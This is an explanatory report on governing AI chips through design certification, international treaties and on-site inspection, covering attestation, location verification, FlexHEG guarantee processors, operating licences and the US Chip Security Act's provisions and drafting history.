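# Certification, treaties and inspection in the governance of AI hardware

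## What would AI hardware rules have to verify, and what are the three ways of doing it?

AI hardware governance is the attempt to control what people do with advanced AI by controlling the chips it runs on. These AI chips are specialised processors for training and running large AI models in data centres. Researchers usually compare clusters of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. Three instruments recur in proposals for governing AI chips: certification of chips against a security standard, treaties between states, and inspection of the places where chips are made and used.

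Part of this is close to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act would oblige the Commerce Secretary to require exported AI chips to have a means of checking their location. It passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026 (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass.

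### Why chips

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power (compute). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern because outsiders can detect it, withhold it and count it.

Large AI clusters are easier to detect than algorithms, which fit on a memory stick, because they take up so much space and power. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division had announced. Nvidia's eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers needed would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A load of that size needs a grid connection, permits and a building that satellites can photograph.

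Withholding works because a chip is a physical object with limited computing capacity. Whoever holds it can disconnect it, and two firms can't use the same capacity at once. But anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government faced this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Chips can also be counted, and their speed, memory and bandwidth can be measured, so a legislator can write a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act already sets extra duties for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations. But developers supply the figures, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU has set up no independent technical means of checking them.

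*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though this figure rests on a single open analysis. Smaller facilities are harder to spot. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and has cooling equipment much like that of an ordinary shop or office. Even a sharp picture of a data centre gives no information about the models running inside.

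Withholding also depends on who has the chip, because whoever has it holds the power to disconnect it. After a sale, that is the buyer, not the government. A regulator must therefore either act before the chip changes hands or keep some control over it afterwards, and which of these is possible depends on the stage of the chip's life.

### The path of a chip

A firm such as Nvidia first designs a chip's circuits and firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. This is the natural time to add a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function in or attached to a chip that reports on, limits or disables its use. A firmware update can add some mechanisms later, but nobody can add new circuits to a finished chip.

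A fabrication plant, most often one owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC, then makes many copies of the design on a silicon wafer. Another plant cuts the wafer into separate dies and packages them. For the most advanced AI chips, the package also holds high-bandwidth memory from a different supplier. Testing before and after packaging separates working parts from faulty ones. This step can make a count of chips inaccurate, because a plant could write off a working die as scrap and so remove it from the total.

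The finished chips go to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which assemble them into machines. According to Avellar and Grunewald, some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders, and some through distributors and resellers. There are few large distributors, but many small resellers scattered across the world. Under current US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does later unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips, which means moving them to an owner, place or use that the rules do not allow.

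Chips in data centres are often used by someone other than their owner, because most AI developers rent computing power from cloud companies. Chips may also leave the data centre early. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, technicians at one American supercomputing centre physically replaced about 0.45% of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have some 450 legitimate removals a year, which could make thefts harder to notice.

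Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes an unbroken chain of custody as the remedy. If a wafer or die goes missing, its most recent holder is responsible. When the chip reaches its final owner, officials enter its unique identifier in a directory, and they update the entry whenever the owner resells or damages the chip. If one owner reports losing a great many chips, an investigation follows. Later proposals call such a record a chip registry and extend it to cover the chip's destruction.

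### What a regulator would want to know

Avellar and Grunewald define verification as obtaining information that establishes, with high confidence, whether someone has broken the rules. A regulator might want to verify five things about a chip: whether it has the required mechanism, whether anyone has altered it, where it is, who owns it, and what it computes.

A verifier must first establish that the mechanism is present and intact, because every later report from the chip depends on this. The basic tool is attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a particular chip about its identity, firmware or activity. Nvidia already fuses keys for this into the H100 at manufacture. But an attacker who extracts a chip's key can forge its reports. This risk has led to interest in tamper-evident chips, on which interference leaves traces that an inspector can find. *Secure, Governable Chips*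 (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that tamper-evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. Full tamper-proofing, which would prevent interference, would make visits less necessary but is harder to build.

Ansari argues that a state with a specialised laboratory could open and edit individual chips but could not plausibly do this to thousands of them. On this view, the greater danger from states is a hidden flaw introduced during design, fabrication or packaging, which every chip in the production run would share. If that is right, checking finished chips one at a time will miss the worst case, because a flawed chip will match all the others in its run.

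Location verification, the leading method for checking where a chip is, usually relies on the delay in the chip's signed replies to servers at known places. The Chip Security Act addresses claims about a chip's location. A chip in a crate or a warehouse sends no replies, so the method doesn't cover the period between export and installation.

Ownership is a legal relation, so no sensor can measure it. A chip can change owners without moving, and a shell company can hide the real buyer. Evidence of ownership has to come from a registry, sales documents and checks on customers.

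The hardest of the five claims to verify is what the chip computes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would permit chips to run existing models but forbid large-scale training. An inspector would have to tell the two apart, preferably without seeing the owner's code and data. One proposed mechanism is an on-chip meter that counts operations. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would periodically log snapshots of the model in training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious design, FlexHEG, which puts a separate guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world to check the chip's activity against agreed rules.

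None of these claims follows from the others. For example, a chip could pass every location check, be unaltered and still be held by its declared owner while a prohibited customer rents it over the internet for a prohibited training run.

A regulator who had settled all five claims for every declared chip would still need to know whether any chips were undeclared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that monitoring the use of declared chips is effective only to the extent that it covers the total stock. Coverage is currently partial. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, which would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

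### Certificates, treaties and inspections

A certificate applies to a design or product, a treaty to states, and an inspection to particular chips and buildings. Because the three instruments apply to different things, more of one does not make up for the lack of another.

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a chip design or product meets a stated standard. One precedent in computer security is FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that covers hardware modules protecting cryptographic keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a similar process might work for a guarantee processor. Certification happens after the chip's design is settled and before mass production. It takes effect later, at the point of sale, if a market-access rule requires a certificate to sell, export or import the chip. A design certificate cannot establish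 that the chip in a given rack came from the approved production line, or that nobody has opened it since.

A treaty obligation determines whom the rule binds. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an international AI agreement into the rules that the parties accept, the institutions that enforce the rules and resolve disputes, and the technical mechanisms for checking compliance. A treaty can create the rules and the institutions, but requiring a technical mechanism does not ensure that a working one exists. The treaty applies to every stage of the chip's path that falls within the territory of a party (a state that has joined), but not to stages in the territory of a non-party.

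Such an obligation is most clearly useful where national law is hard to enforce. The US claims authority under its export law over foreign firms that resell American chips, and its officials can fine them. But Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to trace a chip once a foreign company owns it, because this would require access to company records and possibly visits abroad, both of which need formal cooperation between governments. A treaty is one way to secure that cooperation in advance.

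Inspection checks whether actual chips and sites conform, and it happens at two stages. In review at manufacture, inspectors at fabrication, packaging and testing plants check that the chips match the approved design and that every chip is counted. In on-site inspection, which comes later, authorised outsiders visit a factory, data centre or storage site to examine chips and records.

An inspector who checks only labels and serial numbers can be deceived by replica servers. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. In the alleged scheme, as Avellar and Grunewald describe it, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

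Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first, then requesting a cryptographic attestation from a chip while it is powered on. A dummy server would immediately fail the attestation test. But this stronger test relies on the other instruments. The inspector needs a list of the chips that should be there, some right to enter the building, and a reason to trust the attestation, which depends on whether anyone competent has examined the chip's design.

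### Finding out and preventing

Enforcement, which means punishing breaches or making them impossible, is separate from verification. Avellar and Grunewald say explicitly that their methods detect violations but do not by themselves secure compliance. Somebody still has to investigate the anomaly and then impose a fine, refuse the next shipment or bring a prosecution. Enforcement also depends on verification, since no court can punish a violation it has not heard of. Even a check that a determined smuggler can beat may be worth having if beating it is expensive enough.

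Some hardware-enabled mechanisms enforce rules directly. One proposal would limit the speed of connections between chips so that nobody could join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Another would require an operating licence, a time-limited cryptographic permission without which a chip slows down or stops. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing thousands of small security circuits throughout the chip, each controlling some essential piece of logic. A circuit generates a fresh random number and sends it to an authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser returns a licence valid only for that number. If no valid licence arrives in time, the circuit blocks the logic it controls and the chip's calculations go wrong.

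A chip stops working if its operating licence is not renewed, without anyone having to catch the offender, but the authoriser still needs verification to decide which licences to renew. With no information about where a chip is or what it is doing, the authoriser can only renew for everyone or for no one. CNAS therefore treats on-chip verification and operating licences as complementary. A regulator might, for example, withhold a licence from an owner who acquired chips in breach of export rules or who refuses to take part in legally required verification.

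The methods are also at different stages of development. Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms for technical readiness in April 2026 and judged that physical inspection was already usable, software-based location checks were achievable in the near term, and on-chip metering and hardware off-switches still needed research and development. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make on-chip mechanisms secure enough. Ansari, drawing on the same work, allows about four more years for the new chips to become widespread enough.

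## What does certifying an AI chip establish, and what gives the certificate force?

How much a certificate establishes depends on the procedure behind it. Governments have certified other kinds of security hardware for decades, so a scheme for AI chips could copy working models. But those models weren't designed for AI chips, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* identifies the lack of a suitable standard for tamper protection as a bottleneck for rules that would require such protection.

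### From a written standard to a certificate

Certification begins with a written standard, which lists what a product must do and specifies the equipment, skill, time and access of the attacker it must withstand. Calling a chip "secure" means little without these details, because a chip that resists malicious software sent over a network may fail quickly against someone who has it on a workbench.

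The manufacturer then hires an independent laboratory, which must be accredited by a national body, to test the product. The laboratory sends its findings to a certification body, usually a government agency, which issues a certificate for a named version of the design. After that, somebody has to check that the factory still builds that version, for instance by sampling finished chips. The certification body must also be able to withdraw the certificate if researchers find a serious flaw or the manufacturer changes the design.

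Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, lets the manufacturer choose much of what the laboratory tests. The manufacturer writes a "security target" that lists the threats to the product, the conditions of its use and the functions that counter the threats. Governments or groups of buyers can instead write a "protection profile", a shared set of requirements for a whole type of product, such as smart cards. The certificate usually carries an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the evaluators examined more evidence, such as design documents, source code and, at the top, formal proofs. It does not in itself mean the product withstands a stronger attacker.

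A separate Common Criteria rating covers how strong an attack the product can resist. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, and the top rating is for resistance to attackers with "high attack potential". But evaluators work within the assumptions of the security target. If the target assumes that the chip sits in a guarded room, the chip could get a respectable certificate without anyone having tried to open it.

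FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, is narrower and leaves the applicant less choice. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the US standards institute NIST and its Canadian partner agency issue the certificates. Of the four levels, level 1 requires only production-grade hardware, and level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. A level 3 module must also erase its keys when someone opens a cover. A level 4 module must also detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

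These tests check listed requirements inside a boundary the manufacturer defines. A FIPS certificate for the block that stores an AI chip's keys would therefore be no evidence that the chip counts its operations correctly. Certification at level 4, the highest level, is also rare. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* found four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an attack had succeeded against an older IBM coprocessor.

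### The design and the unit

Both schemes certify designs. A laboratory tests a few samples, and the certificate covers every unit of the same version. It remains valid even if the factory swaps a component in some units or a counterfeiter copies the label, so it is not evidence about any single unit.

A secret key fused into each chip at manufacture lets a verifier partly check that a chip in use matches the certified version. The manufacturer gives each chip a different key and records the matching public key. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a random number. The chip signs the number together with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's record and the fingerprint against the certified version. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot replay an old answer.

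The H100 already has the parts for such an exchange. As Ansari describes it, the chip checks at start-up that Nvidia has signed its firmware, and a secure area of the server's main processor verifies the chip's report. A report that passes is evidence that a genuine key is present and that the chip started with approved firmware.

Attestation is weaker evidence about the rest of the hardware. A factory could put a valid key into a chip with altered circuits. An owner could also disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, which on a poorly protected device lets unapproved firmware through. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this as the most common physical attack on the start-up check. Attestation on commercial processors also has a history of being broken.

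One remedy, considered in the same report, is to derive the key from the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, a technique known as a physically unclonable function. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the chip can no longer produce the right key or sign anything. A valid signature would then be evidence that the enclosure is intact, as well as evidence about the chip. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without other sensors.

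### What there would be to certify

A scheme could certify something as small as a location-reporting function in existing firmware or as extensive as FlexHEG. Dalrymple (2025), who originated FlexHEG, presents it in the talk *flexHEG* as a set of security requirements for hardware, which makes it roughly comparable to a draft protection profile. Its three main parts are the guarantee processor, the secure enclosure and a mechanism for the chip to disable itself.

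The guarantee processor reduces what the laboratory has to evaluate. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and its design is a trade secret. A separate processor that only checks rules can be much simpler, and its designers can publish it in full without revealing how the AI chip works. In the version that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours for strong guarantees, all data and instructions pass through a component called an interlock before entering the AI chip. The guarantee processor reads them there, so evaluators need to trust less of what happens inside the AI chip.

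The interlock also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure so that only approved chips can read it, which lets the guarantee processor limit which chips work together in a cluster. The computing power this takes depends on where the designers put the boundary. The report estimates that encrypting all traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power. Encrypting traffic on the slower PCIe connection would take about 0.5%, and encrypting all traffic to the chip's memory about 11%.

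The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Sensors measure the resistance or capacitance of a conductor that runs through the walls, and a battery keeps them working when the power is off. Cryptographic coprocessors have used such enclosures for decades, but an AI chip gives off far more heat, up to 1,200 watts in the case of Nvidia's B200. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through a barrier that should have no openings. An enclosure around a whole rack is easier to build, but when chips fail, technicians could not open it for repairs without undermining the security. A break-in would also expose every chip in the rack.

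When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its keys. It may also destroy the chip's ability to compute. One option is to discharge large capacitors into the circuits, and designers could add these capacitors to existing products. Another is to build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently, but this requires changes to the chip itself. The most experimental proposal is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

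How much protection the mechanism must provide depends on the attacker the standard assumes. A tamper-evident enclosure may be enough against someone who wants to cheat while appearing to comply, because traces of tampering would expose them. Traces won't deter an attacker who is prepared to break the rules openly, so the chip has to stop working before they gain control of it. A certificate would be easy to misread if it didn't specify which attacker the laboratory assumed.

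Updates also complicate certification, because FIPS certificates apply to particular versions of hardware and firmware, and the FlexHEG designers suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install new firmware every three months. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the processor accept an update only if a set number of authorised parties have signed it. A laboratory could certify that this signature check works, but it could not certify in advance the rules that the parties will later sign, so each update would need its own quick review or would rest on trust in the signatories.

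Certification is also limited by what a chip can detect. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of an AI system that searches software for vulnerabilities. The computation may be the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so even a perfectly built guarantee processor couldn't distinguish the two uses.

### How far along the hardware is

Ansari's ratings give the broadest view of readiness. He merged overlapping proposals from the literature and placed each resulting mechanism on a four-step scale, on which "Requires R&D" means technically plausible but without a working prototype. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms appear more than once below because their variants differ in readiness.

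| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud usage and billing records; workload classification with cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis | Physical inspection | Cloud access control; export controls; compute licensing through reports; monitoring of factories and equipment |
| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; software-based location checks; chip registry | Attestation on existing commercial hardware | Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip; full production controls |
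| Requires R&D | On-chip metering | Attestation of whole workloads; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; attestation that resists states | Hardware off-switches; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | On-chip networking limits; political acceptance of remote disablement |

The third row contains most of what a chip certificate might cover. The mechanisms regulators can use today are largely administrative and work without certified hardware. The ratings come from one author's reading of other people's papers, not from tests, but they agree with the more detailed work on the individual designs.

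The CNAS figures that Ansari uses for development and spread add up to five and a half to eight years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gets a similar range from a different calculation. It roughly estimates that getting FlexHEG hardware into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, then adds 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on work by Epoch AI, for older chips to lose their usefulness at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts in earnest. If one started at the end of 2026, the two estimates together would put the finish between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034. Adding parts to existing servers or changing firmware would be faster but less secure.

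*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, set an earlier target of "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. It said that any technically viable way around the checks, even for a sophisticated attacker, should leave the device permanently inoperable. Petrie and colleagues described a more modest project that was already under way, a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

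The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants. The largest was $1.2 million for the engineering firm Amodo Design, and another $564,000 was for a project on standards infrastructure. These sums are small compared with the cost of developing a leading AI chip.

The 2025 aim seems to have been met only in part, if at all. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* mentions an existing prototype that monitors a chip's power use. In an undated entry in the PL Network directory, a team claims to have demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. In related research on confidential computing, Wang et al. (2025) built a prototype that secures the PCIe traffic between a server and its accelerators. But in June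 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called FlexHEG modules "conceptual". In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* listed on-chip mechanisms and tamper-proof enclosures among "proposed solutions", and Ansari put FlexHEG among the mechanisms without working prototypes. Ansari's rating may be a little harsh given the claimed demonstrations, but none of these sources describes a device that has passed the memo's test.

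The 2024 memo said that secure chips would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. By April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, had concluded that early versions would need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justify trusting the hardware completely before it had been widely used. Inspectors would also need a registry to find the chips. This is a significant concession, because the original FlexHEG proposal was the strongest argument that certification could replace treaties and inspection.

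### Stronger attackers than the standards assume

The usual objection to borrowing commercial standards is that they assume weaker attackers than states. Ansari notes that Nvidia built the H100's protections for cloud companies, which need to keep their customers' data separate. He cites a RAND report that found these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Designers of confidential computing systems generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. According to the abstract of a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, an attacker with enough time can image a chip and extract its secrets even while it is running.

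Enclosures only partly address this. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges that states can probably compromise the best enclosures now available, and that the cost of compromising each additional device is hard to estimate.

A standard for AI chips would most need to measure that cost per device. Breaking one chip is of little use to someone who wants a large cluster, unless it makes the rest accessible too. Suppose a chip responds to tampering by destroying the key to its firmware. An attacker who obtains one readable copy of that firmware, perhaps from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, may be able to revive every chip of the same model.

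Common Criteria evaluations of smart cards are a partial precedent for testing this, because evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. A standard for AI chips could do the same and require each repetition to take a minimum amount of effort. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against applying an existing certificate to AI chips than against writing a new standard that assumes the attacker is a state. The harder problem is that it might take several years for any product to pass such a standard.

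### What makes a certificate bind

A certificate obliges nobody until a rule refers to it. FIPS 140 owes much of its influence to government purchasing. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules, so suppliers who want to sell to them have their modules tested. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests the same approach for chips in high-security government systems. It also suggests adding tamper protection and attestation to the requirements of FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. The FedRAMP change could cover more chips, since private cloud companies own far more AI chips than the government does.

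An import ban applies even to sellers who don't seek government contracts. The US already bars the import and sale of most radio equipment that lacks authorisation from its communications regulator, and accredited private bodies do much of the certifying. A similar rule for AI chips would control which chips enter the domestic market, but not those shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in a third country.

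Export rules can cover those chips, and an exemption can be the reward for certification. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a 2024 RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, examined which technical features might justify exempting advanced chips from US export controls. One candidate was an operating licence that would cut the chip to 1% of its normal performance if it expired. Ansari notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Another candidate, called "fixed set", would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. The RAND researchers wanted more work on whether such mechanisms could stay secure in an adversary's hands.

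*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written by Burga for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, contains the most detailed legal draft. It starts from an exemption in the January 2025 export rules that let a firm in a partly restricted country receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without an export licence, with no limit for the country as a whole. Burga worried that smugglers can set up a shell company in days for a few thousand dollars. He would cut the limit to 200 chips for less trusted destinations and keep 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certificate.

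The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, would certify a chip model as a whole, with help from the Defense Department and NIST. The manufacturer would have to prove that chips of that model can regularly confirm that they have not moved to a forbidden place, or that they become much less useful for prohibited activities, or both. The manufacturer would also have to show that the protection resists or reveals tampering and that bypassing it takes "significant time or cost proportional to the number of items". Exporters would immediately report any sign of successful tampering, and BIS could revoke the certificate.

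This is looser than Common Criteria or FIPS. BIS would set goals rather than a technical specification, and the draft requires no accredited laboratory. Burga defends the discretion by arguing that nobody can yet write precise requirements for mechanisms that don't exist, and that BIS lacks the staff to test them itself. But two chips with the same certificate might then have quite different abilities. One might only report its location, while the other might be able to shut down. Outside auditors could make certification somewhat more rigorous, and Avellar and Grunewald include accredited third parties among those who could carry out export checks.

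The draft would also need rewriting, even if its reasoning still holds, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the January framework, the draft's legal basis. That reasoning has a precedent in a 2016 rule that exempts sensitive data from some export restrictions if its owner encrypts it to a set standard. According to Burga, all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and use it in their marketing.

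Burga prefers an incentive to a general mandate because many mechanisms still need years of research, and requiring them on every exported chip could damage the industry. He accepts a mandate for well-understood functions such as location checks, the approach the Chip Security Act takes. If a certified mechanism proved easy to bypass, the buyer would return to the old limit of 1,700 chips, so the proposal adds little risk to the rules he started from. He would not use certificates to open sales to China or Russia, because he thinks a determined state might bypass the mechanisms.

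### Who gains

Certification would give sellers access to customers. Burga values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. At that price, his proposal would let a manufacturer sell a single firm up to $42.5 million worth of certified chips a year without a licence, compared with $5 million worth of uncertified ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that manufacturers would rather meet one multilateral standard than maintain separate product lines for different national rules. Governments would get a means of oversight that stays with the chip wherever it goes.

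A credible certificate also helps buyers, who can't easily test a chip's security themselves and would otherwise have to rely on the seller's word. The encryption and tamper protection that serve a regulator can also stop thieves from copying a valuable AI model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that demand for model security will pay for much of the early development.

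These gains have limits. The FlexHEG reports give rough guesses of the cost increase buyers would tolerate: 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and perhaps 20% with strong political backing. Many buyers would also dislike owning a chip that a foreign government might be able to switch off. The seller's reward is an exemption from export controls, so if a government relaxes those controls for everyone, the exemption loses its value and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for the tests.

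### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead. The organisation would check whether a country's laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards for civilian AI, and the country would remain responsible for supervising its own firms. The proposal is modelled on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well states oversee their airlines and the US can restrict flights by carriers from states that fall short.

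Trade restrictions would give the certificate its force. Participating countries would refuse to import goods that embody AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could withhold AI chips and other inputs from those jurisdictions. Even a government that cared little about AI safety would then have a commercial reason to adopt the standards.

Certifying chips and auditing jurisdictions catch different failures. Product certification works even where the local regulator is weak or corrupt, as long as the hardware stays secure, but it cannot establish that a cloud company checks who its customers are. An audit of the jurisdiction can cover those checks, along with ownership records and the treatment of violators, but it depends on officials continuing to do their jobs after the auditors leave. Revoking the certificate of one chip model hurts one manufacturer, whereas decertifying a country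 hurts all its AI firms, including those that obeyed the rules, and an international body may hesitate to do that to a powerful member.

A scheme could certify both chips and countries, for example by allowing uncertified chips only in certified countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes an arrangement between the two, in which regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN would attest the hardware and handle disputes. This would give countries that make no chips some part in judging them. But a certificate for either a chip or a country gains its holder little unless the markets that demand it are large enough to be worth entering.

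## What happens when one country's market rules stand alone?

American firms design most of the leading AI chips, and US export law still applies to those chips after they leave the country. No other country is in as strong a position to set conditions on its own, so recent American rules are the best evidence of how much one government can achieve without a treaty. The rules get their force from control of supply, because a foreign buyer must accept US terms, find chips elsewhere or smuggle them.

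### What the Chip Security Act requires

In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, offered a full version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" for every data-centre AI chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to any other country the Secretary names.

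A chip security mechanism need not be in the chip at all. The definition covers:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements, by a company with its headquarters in the United States or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which the chip answers a "ping" from a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
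- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the bill are legal declarations by companies, not the cryptographic signatures that chips produce. A US company making one must also certify that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

The Secretary chooses among these options, need not pick the strongest, and may set different ones for different regions and parties. For example, Commerce could accept a yearly declaration from an American cloud company in Germany and demand pings from a new reseller in Malaysia. The exporter has no right to pick the cheapest method. This is not certification in the sense of Common Criteria or FIPS, because the text contains no security standard and no accredited laboratory, and no body would issue a certificate for a chip design.

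The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. If that were 31 December 2026, they would fall as follows.

| Time allowed | Latest date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | July 2027 | Report to Congress on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose |
| 270 days | September 2027 | Proposed regulations |
| 1 year | December 2027 | Final rule, and the requirement itself |
| 2 years | December 2028 | First assessment of stronger mechanisms, repeated yearly for three years |
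| 2 years after that assessment | December 2030 | Requirement to use the stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary wants one |

The initial requirement may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A better method that appeared six months later could be added only in the second stage, which is optional.

Commerce could also waive any part of the Act, but only after finding that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that applying them is inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers have not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The third finding concerns the main way a national rule could fail, which is that buyers might turn to chips the rule doesn't cover.

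The Act also has several exclusions. It does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, geofences or anything else that may hinder how a chip works, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It puts no duty on companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, which a separate Foundry Due Diligence Rule covers. Chips inside the United States are exempt. These exclusions limit only what the Act itself requires. Another clause preserves Commerce's powers under other laws, so the Act is not a general ban on operating licences or off-switches.

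Under the Chip Security Act, the Secretary may keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be the beginning of a chip registry, and may compel designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to making the record optional, because it would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects to "periodic" audits, because a company with enough warning of an inspection can move the evidence.

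### How the bill changed on its way

Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. An early draft from Huizenga's office, *Chip Security Act* (2025), presented the mechanisms partly as a way to relax export controls, because partners could receive larger shipments if the United States could detect smuggling. Burga proposed the same bargain for certified chips. The later text reduces this to a duty to recommend where controls could become more flexible.

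Other parts of the bill became weaker. The original deadline for the basic requirement was 180 days, according to Rehman, who suspects that industry pressure lengthened it. The deadline was a year by August 2025, when Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the previous defence package through an amendment (US House of Representatives, 2025). That amendment still required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The June 2026 text requires only verification of whether a chip has been diverted, which an audit can provide.

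The wording softened again between March and June 2026. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, called for verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and for a final rule that includes a duty to report failed checks and tampering. The June version calls for verification to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations, and the final rule "may include" the reporting duty. Without that duty, the Act would not require an exporter who learned that a chip had stopped responding to tell anyone.

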